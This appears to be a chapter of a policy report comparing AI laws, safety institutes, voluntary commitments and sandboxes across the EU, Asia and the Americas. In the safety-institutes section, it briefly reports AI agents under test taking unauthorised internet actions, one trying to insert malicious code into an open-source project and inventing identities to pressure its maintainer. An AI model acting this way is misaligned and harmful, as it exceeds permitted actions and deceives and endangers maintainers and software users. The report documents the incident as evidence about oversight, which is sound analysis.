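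The gap between having rules and making them legally binding is clearest in testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six are in binding law, and 90 of the 136 let the organisation assess itself. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to carry out adversarial testing and can fine them if they do not. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no other jurisdiction imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one. That article only obliges companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI verified or certified before they offer it. The abstract is right if a duty to make an effort does not count as a binding evaluation duty, which seems the better reading.

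Reporting duties are even patchier. To be enforceable, a duty has to specify whom to tell, what triggers a report, when it is due and the consequence of not reporting. Only three provisions include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are European, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report harm from their own use of generative AI within 72 hours.

Other governments that borrowed from the AI Act took mainly its high-risk category, even though the high-risk rules are the hardest part of the Act to transfer. None of them adopted the Act's category of general-purpose models by name, although South Korea has a similar one.

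The study is tilted towards the EU, as its authors acknowledge. They took their four subjects and their definition of general-purpose AI partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to cover them best. They also counted sections, so a section banning one kind of fake video counts as much as one requiring every developer to test its models. Comparing whole national laws shows more clearly what each government kept and left out.

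### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU, South Korea regulates AI mainly by use. "High-impact" uses include medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. Companies in these fields must manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and developers of the largest models have extra safety duties.

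The Korean law has no list of banned practices and does not require an outside body to check high-risk products before sale. Companies decide for themselves whether their system is high-impact, but they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the law, to confirm. About half of the law concerns support for the industry, including data centres, research and training.

Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. For breaking the high-risk rules, the EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would risk a fine of up to €30 million in the EU, more than a thousand times the Korean maximum. For a large company, an order from the Korean ministry to stop or correct a service is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

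The ministry has not yet imposed even these fines, because it set aside the first year for guidance. That period ends in January 2027, and the employers' federation has asked for more time, arguing that the detailed criteria are still unsettled (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, a report in a Korean technology newspaper). Companies were already unsure in July which systems count as high-impact, according to the Korean business news service 이데일리 (2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*). An amendment that took effect that month directed public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, but it did not settle which systems are high-impact. National ethics principles followed in August, with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts said the principles had no legal force and gave companies little specific direction (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles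 lack binding force, specificity*).

### Japan

Japan considered binding rules and decided against them. In early 2024 a team in the ruling party proposed legal duties and penalties for developers of the largest models. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains neither. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, requires a national plan, and tells companies to cooperate with government policy. Under the Act, officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance, but they cannot impose fines. The Act has none of the EU's risk categories or product checks.

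Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law, but the wording is firm. A June 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to fill in check sheets and retest their systems after a major update. Companies that do not sell to the government can ignore it, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of national-security screening of telecommunications suppliers, where the guidance named no suppliers but everybody understood which ones it was aimed at.

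### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law is closer to the EU's than any other passed so far. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes many of the Vietnamese law's concepts as taken from the AI Act. Providers must classify their systems as high, medium or low risk before release, according to the state news agency VietnamPlus. An earlier draft had a fourth, "unacceptable" level, which would have banned uses such as manipulation that causes serious harm, according to the news site VietNamNet. The final version drops that level but moves such bans into a separate list of prohibited acts.

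Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further than its model, the EU AI Act, in one respect, because it covers research as well as the supply and use of AI. The EU act excludes research and development before a product reaches the market. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement. VietNamNet reported that a draft capped fines at 2 billion dong (about $76,000), but the law as passed lets the government set the amounts.

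The law leaves many other details to later regulations. Vietnam's ministry can write these without waiting for independent standards bodies, so it may be quicker than the EU, which has to wait for them. Until the regulations are written, companies have to classify their own systems with little guidance.

### Bills that stalled in Brazil, Chile and Canada

Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill unanimously on 10 December 2024. Much like the EU AI Act, the bill sorts AI by risk, bans some uses and gives people rights when a machine makes a decision about them. Senators changed it a good deal before the vote. The seventh version of the committee's report took social media algorithms off the high-risk list and made preliminary assessments compulsory only for generative and general-purpose AI, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. The bill also requires developers to pay for the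 copyrighted works they train on, which is stricter than the European rule, as The Rio Times notes.

Brazil's data protection authority would coordinate enforcement with the regulators of each industry. Fines would reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2 per cent of revenue, according to *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* by FairNow, a company that sells compliance software. Brazil's data-protection law, which is adapted from the GDPR, sets the same limits, so the senators borrowed the penalties from that law and not from the AI Act.

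The Chamber of Deputies had planned to vote on the bill on 27 May 2026 but did not, according to the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire in *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In June the Chamber's president said the text was unfinished and needed an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). Brazil's 18 binding provisions therefore come from criminal law and from rules that its judicial and electoral authorities made for courts and campaigns, not from this bill.

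Chile's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2024. One Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's text closely followed the AI Act, and that universities, companies and civil society opposed it at the hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

Canada tried earlier, introducing its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left ministers to define them later, and critics objected that Parliament was voting on an undefined category. In late 2023 the government brought the bill closer to the EU's law by proposing a list of high-impact uses, along with duties for general-purpose AI. The maximum penalty for the worst offences would have been 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. The bill lapsed when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau,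 had Parliament suspended in January 2025, and no general AI law has replaced it. Canada relies on a voluntary code. A Canadian expert told the researchers that the code has little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

### California and Colorado

The two best-known American state laws resemble different parts of the AI Act. Colorado's 2024 law was close to the Act's rules for high-risk AI. It covered AI that makes important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care, and required developers and users to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Users also had to carry out impact assessments. The state's attorney general could seek up to $20,000 for each violation.

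Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law while asking the legislature to improve it, and lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that criticised Colorado's by name. In May 2026, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law keeps the duties to inform people and explain unfavourable decisions, but drops the compulsory risk programmes and impact assessments.

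California's 2025 law, SB 53, regulates developers of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They have to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect staff who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and to be able to shut a model down.

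California's SB 53 overlaps with the EU's rules on general-purpose models without copying them. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the California terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct European counterparts. SB 53 also relies more on disclosure than the EU rules do. A developer must publish how it handles serious risks and follow what it has published, but the law does not specify what the tests must show.

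| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea | In force, fines suspended | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | In force | None | None |
| Vietnam | In force | Ministry of Science and Technology | Left to the government |
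| Brazil | Before the Chamber of Deputies | Data protection authority, with sector regulators | 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of revenue |
| Canada | Lapsed in January 2025 | Minister | 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of worldwide revenue |
| California | In force | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| Colorado (2024 law) | Replaced before it applied | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |

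### Does legal tradition predict who legislates?

If La Porta and colleagues are right that civil-law countries lean towards state control and common-law countries towards markets, civil-law countries should have more binding AI law. The mapping allows a rough check across 16 countries, leaving out the EU itself and Israel, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which have mixed legal systems. Five of the seven common-law countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, India and Singapore) have binding provisions of their own on general-purpose AI, while Kenya and Nigeria have none. Four of the nine civil-law countries (Brazil, Peru, South Korea and Taiwan) have such provisions, while Chile, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland do not.

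The common-law countries are ahead, contrary to the theory, but the difference could easily be luck. If the nine countries with binding provisions were scattered among the 16 at random, the chance that five or more would be common-law countries is

$$\frac{\binom{9}{5}\binom{7}{2}+\binom{9}{6}\binom{7}{1}+\binom{9}{7}\binom{7}{0}}{\binom{16}{7}} = \frac{3{,}270}{11{,}440} \approx 0.29.$$

If France and Germany are counted as having binding law, because the AI Act applies there directly, the two groups are almost equal, at five of seven and six of nine. The comparison is also crude, because it treats a country with a single criminal provision the same as one with a whole regulatory system.

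Places with similar legal traditions have regulated AI differently. Japan and South Korea both based their private law largely on German models, which reached South Korea partly through Japanese colonial rule. Japan has no binding provisions on general-purpose AI, while South Korea has eight, including duties that depend on a model's computing power. Britain and California, which both have common-law systems, also differ. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to developers of general-purpose models as such, whereas California's duties apply to those developers.

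If legal tradition made two places from the same family choose alike 80 per cent of the time, both pairs would differ only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if each place tossed a coin. Both pairs do differ, but this is only limited evidence against a strong effect of legal tradition, because people talk about these two pairs partly for their contrasts. Britain and Australia, which both rely on guidance and sector-specific laws, would have given the opposite impression.

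Legal tradition may still affect which foreign laws a country's lawyers read. A committee of jurists drafted the text behind Brazil's bill, and Brazilian lawyers have long learned from European codes. This fits Alan Watson's view that lawyers borrow from sources they regard as authoritative. But Kenya and Nigeria are common-law countries, and their parliaments are also considering comprehensive bills that impose duties on providers, so European-style regulation does not appeal only to civil-law countries.

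### Industry, trade and capacity

Industrial policy explains several cases better than legal tradition does. Japan wants companies to build and use more AI, and named its law accordingly. South Korea put promotion and regulation in one statute and kept the fines low. Brazilian industry groups warn that the copyright rules could drive AI training abroad and undermine 23 billion reais of government investment. Canada prefers to regulate sector by sector, and the expert interviewed by the researchers attributed this to its wish to commercialise its research.

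Schwab and colleagues noticed that Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the strictest duties in the sample, while countries with larger AI industries mostly prefer voluntary rules. They leave open whether one causes the other. California is an exception, since it has more frontier developers than anywhere else and regulates them directly. Having the companies there may help, because a government can more easily enforce rules against a company with offices and staff in its territory. Kenya, for example, would have trouble collecting a fine from an American developer.

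Pressure from the United States is another possible cause. In late 2025 South Korea promised that its digital regulations would not discriminate against American companies, and Washington has opened a trade investigation into Brazil's digital policies. But Korean employers also wanted the fines delayed, which could explain the delay without foreign pressure. Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before President Trump took office, so his administration cannot have caused that, though it may have discouraged a new bill. Vietnam fits this explanation least well. It sells far more to the United States than to the EU, yet it passed the law most like the EU's while it was negotiating over American tariffs.

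Trade with Europe gives countries less reason to copy the AI Act than it gave them to copy the GDPR, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions. In *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*, on a Korean technology news site, 이 and 남 (2026) report that Korean companies expected little extra effect at home when the EU began to enforce its general-purpose AI rules in August 2026, since they already had to follow Korea's AI Basic Act. Exporters still had to prepare, according to the article.

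Administrative capacity is a better predictor of what governments can do with a law than of whether they pass one. Japan could run a licensing system but does not want to, while Vietnam passed its law before working out the details. Most countries have given responsibility for AI to existing bodies. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, and about four in five existed before they took on that role. Of the 31 that governments created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those four is only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

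### Guidance that companies obey

Some scholars attribute these choices to legal culture or political values. In *Authority Without Power* (1991), John Haley argued that Japanese officials have few powers of compulsion and so rely on persuasion and consent. Japan's AI law, which offers guidance and imposes no fines, fits that description well. Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) traces the differences between American, Chinese and European regulation to beliefs about markets, the state and individual rights. Robert Kagan's account of the United States also fits California and Colorado, where elected attorneys general enforce the laws in court.

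But informal compliance also occurs in countries with quite different cultures. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that companies resisted at first, but that chatbots on commercial sites now do so.

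These cases suggest that companies follow guidance when its author has some other power over them, such as through a licence or a government contract, which is a simpler explanation than culture. None of the sample's five documents on financial services is a statute, but four of them contain 15 of the study's 55 recommendations that come from a body able to enforce them. Such guidance has limited reach because a bank supervisor can influence banks but not the company that built the model they use.

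This explanation also does not account for why Japanese companies with no licence or contract at stake would follow a ministry's advice, although the evidence that they do comes largely from one interview. To separate culture from dependence, researchers would have to compare how well similar companies in several countries follow the same sort of guidance, both when they have a licence to lose and when they do not. The existing data do not allow this comparison because they cover only about 20 jurisdictions, most of which differ in wealth, industry and politics as well as law.

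### Mismatch in lower-income countries

Critics worry most about poorer countries that copy rules made for richer ones. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji argue that international AI governance neglects the priorities of most of the world's population, and they see national and regional strategies as the most promising way to correct this. No African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI.

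Much of the AI Act also concerns companies that develop AI, while poorer countries mainly buy and use it. The analyst Anton Leicht thinks that middle powers waste their effort when they try to constrain frontier developers, and should regulate how people use AI instead. Most of the provisions in the mapping already regulate use. The drawback of his advice is that nobody can check a model's dangerous abilities by looking only at how one bank or hospital uses it.

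Berkowitz and colleagues studied older legal transplants and found that countries that received foreign law without adapting it tended to end up with weaker institutions, which gives the critics some support. Kenya's bill, for instance, would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, who would have to compete with larger governments and AI companies for specialists. But a country with few regulators may gain more from a clear list of banned uses than one whose courts and agencies already deal with most abuses.

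Nobody can yet test these predictions, because the bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have not become law. Vietnam, a lower-middle-income country until very recently, comes closest to a test, but companies there with existing systems have until at least March 2027 to comply.

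## Have AI safety institutes, voluntary commitments and sandboxes been easier to copy than laws?

Governments have copied AI safety institutes and regulatory sandboxes more readily than the AI Act, mainly because a ministry or regulator can usually set one up without a new statute. AI companies have also signed voluntary commitments, which need no legislation. But governments can change the institutes as easily as they created them, and almost none of the institutes can compel developers to do anything. Companies have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, and a sandbox helps few firms unless the regulator publishes what it learns.

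### Safety institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit. Its staff test the most advanced models, often before release. For example, they try to get past a model's safeguards and measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The institute is a directorate of the science ministry, so the government did not need an act of Parliament to create it.

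Other governments also used existing organisations. Japan put its institute in an information-technology agency, and Singapore gave the job to a university research centre. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) also lists institutes in the United States, Australia, Canada, France, India, Kenya, South Korea and the EU. In June 2026, Germany decided to create one. Its government has not yet settled what the institute will do, and four cities are competing to host it. The digital industry association wants it to study only the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological independence. Researchers at a national AI centre want it to cover privacy, employment and health care as well.

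The mapping by Schwab and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much easier institutes are to copy than laws. Eleven of its 20 jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU and South Korea have binding law that makes developers assess the risks of their models. Of the eleven bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. (Kenya is not among the eleven, perhaps because the mapping counts only bodies that a policy document names.)

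An institute without powers can find that a model helps hackers but be unable to delay its release. Britain's institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Wählisch points out that an institute that harshly criticises a company could lose access to its models, while the company can mention the government's tests in its own reports without disclosing the results.

Access also depends on the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to be sure that American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Trump administration reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI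 Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days without access and concludes that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

Testing methods have been easier to share than access to developers' models. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the free testing software that the British institute wrote. Kahn-Freund compared laws that transfer easily to a carburettor, which can be fitted to another car, and laws that depend on their surroundings to a kidney, which a new body may reject. Inspect is like the carburettor, but a good relationship with developers is closer to the kidney.

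Institutes need skilled people even to apply the methods safely. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Staff had given the agents internet access without actively monitoring them. If this can happen at the most experienced institute, a new one with a few recruits should probably start with less dangerous tests.

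### New names and new masters

All the bodies in this table began with "safety" in their names, and all have since dropped it.

| Body | Original name | Name in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute |
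| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, when ministers wanted more emphasis on crime and national security and less on bias. The Canadian institute's new name seems to have changed little. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) still used the old one. It commits the two institutes to share information on the risks of advanced AI.

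The American institute has changed most. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused its mission on national security and competitiveness. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the administration officially replaced the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. The centre's current name uses the new term.

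Its independence also came into question. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). By November the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). No statute prevented the earlier changes to its name and mission. With a statute, a government would at least have to change the law in public, though it could still apply political pressure.

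The international network began in November 2024 and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

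Members do not necessarily want the same things from the network. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US centre, wrote that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Members can still agree on how to run a test, but agreeing on which results should stop a release would be much harder, and the guidance does not cover it.

### The Seoul commitments

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain at what level a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments have no penalties, and no official body decides whether a company has kept them.

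Publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, including most of the largest developers, so about two-fifths of the 20 signatories had not kept this promise.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent on protecting models from theft. Low scores may partly reflect secrecy, since a company can guard its models well without describing how.

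Some cases are disputed. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments set no deadline for publishing the documents after a release, so both sides could claim to be right.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Outside testers could check some of the promises, but they report that their access is inconsistent and lasts days instead of weeks.

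### What a promise without a penalty is worth

Voluntary AI commitments work like relational contracts. A company owes no damages for breaking one, so its only reason to keep its promise is the value of the future relationship.

Suppose a developer could earn €50 million by skipping a promised test and getting a model to market sooner (all these amounts are invented). The government's goodwill is worth €5 million a year to the company, and the relationship has an 80 per cent chance of continuing each year. Its expected future value is then €20 million, so the company skips the test. If the government were a bigger customer and its goodwill were worth €15 million a year, the future value would be €60 million, and the company would run the test even if no law required it.

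This may be why people say that Japanese companies follow informal guidance. Many of them deal with the same ministry for decades and sell to the government, so the relationship matters a lot to them. Some evidence from AI fits this. Japan led the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code for AI developers, and Fujitsu, NEC and NTT were among the 20 organisations that filed the first public reports on how they follow it. But filing a report is a small burden compared with delaying a product, and Japanese companies had a special reason to support a Japanese initiative.

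American companies also follow informal requests when they depend on whoever is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have complied with the White House's request about British testers, although it was not a law. The difference between the two countries may therefore be smaller than their reputations suggest.

A published promise carries a legal risk in the United States that it may not carry elsewhere, because federal and state officials can sue a company for deceiving consumers. This gives lawyers a reason to draft promises vaguely or add exceptions. The American government finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether companies were keeping to it.

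### From promise to law

Legislators have since turned parts of these commitments into legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. In these cases legislators copied companies, several of which had frameworks before any legislature required one.

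Penalties change a company's decision only if they are large. The EU can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Even a 15 per cent chance of that fine costs €45 million on average. That amount and the €20 million of goodwill in the example are together enough to make the company run the test. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would barely affect the same company's decision, unless the state could prove dozens of violations or the publicity hurt sales.

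The EU's Code of Practice falls between a voluntary commitment and a law, because its details bind only the companies that sign it. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016. It accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied in the first round, and 18 of those went on to test. The regulator could give a firm a restricted licence, advise it on how the rules applied, or waive some of its own rules for the trial.

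Financial sandboxes spread quickly, and by late 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 in 57 countries. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that British firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms outside it. However, the regulator chose the firms, and investors may have treated its choice as a recommendation, so the supervision itself may explain only part of the difference.

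Sandboxes depend on what a regulator is allowed to do. Germany's financial regulator declined to open one because it did not consider promoting firms part of its job.

The AI Act gave regulators that job. Each member state must set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. The amendment postponed the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A company agrees a plan with the authority, gets advice as it develops its system, and receives a report at the end that it can use as evidence of compliance. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the trial, but the company remains liable for harm to others.

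Member states have set up their sandboxes in different ways:

- Spain created its sandbox by decree in 2023, before the AI Act became law. In 2025 it chose 12 high-risk systems, and it later published 16 guides for other companies based on the trial.
- Denmark's digital agency and data protection authority run a joint sandbox, which began by advising on data protection.
- Luxembourg's data protection authority runs its own.
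- Germany's telecoms regulator began with a simulation, in which officials and companies rehearsed the procedure.

Protection from fines is of little use to these companies yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. The main benefit for now is advice, which regulators have to give while most of the technical standards do not yet exist.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that nobody can remove all the uncertainty from the AI Act in advance, and that some of it is useful because companies, testers and officials have to work out together what a vague requirement means in practice. National authorities collect these lessons and pass them to the European Commission, which can amend the rules. They want legal certainty in the long run but warn against fixing the details too early.

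This addresses Kaplow's concern that lawmakers who leave details until later often learn little in the meantime. But companies bear the uncertainty, and the argument holds only if the lessons reach people outside the sandbox. Suppose, using invented numbers, that supervising one company costs a regulator €100,000 and that the answers it finds are worth €10,000 to any company with the same questions. Supervising 12 companies then costs €1.2 million. The answers are worth €120,000 if the regulator keeps them private, but €10 million if it publishes them and 1,000 companies use them. Spain's guides are therefore probably more valuable than the 12 trials alone, and a country that copied only the trials would miss most of the benefit.

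### Would more legal power help?

Institutes and sandboxes need little legal change, which is a good explanation for how quickly they spread, but probably not the only one. Britain helped other countries set up their institutes, and the summits gave governments a reason to announce something. Some institutes may also be examples of isomorphic mimicry, where a government gains credit for an office that tests very little.

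The lack of a statute is only one reason the institutes are weak. Even if a small country passed a law, American developers could ignore it or withhold their products.

Weak institutes can also be useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Developers generally want to fix such flaws, so the institute doesn't need to force them. Legal power matters more when the remedy is to delay a profitable model, because voluntary arrangements are least reliable then.

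The EU has the opposite problem from Britain. Its AI Office can fine developers, but it buys in some of its expertise, including help from METR on assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Germany's new institute could combine expertise with enforcement by testing models and referring serious findings to the AI Office, but the government has not yet decided when the institute would have to refer them.
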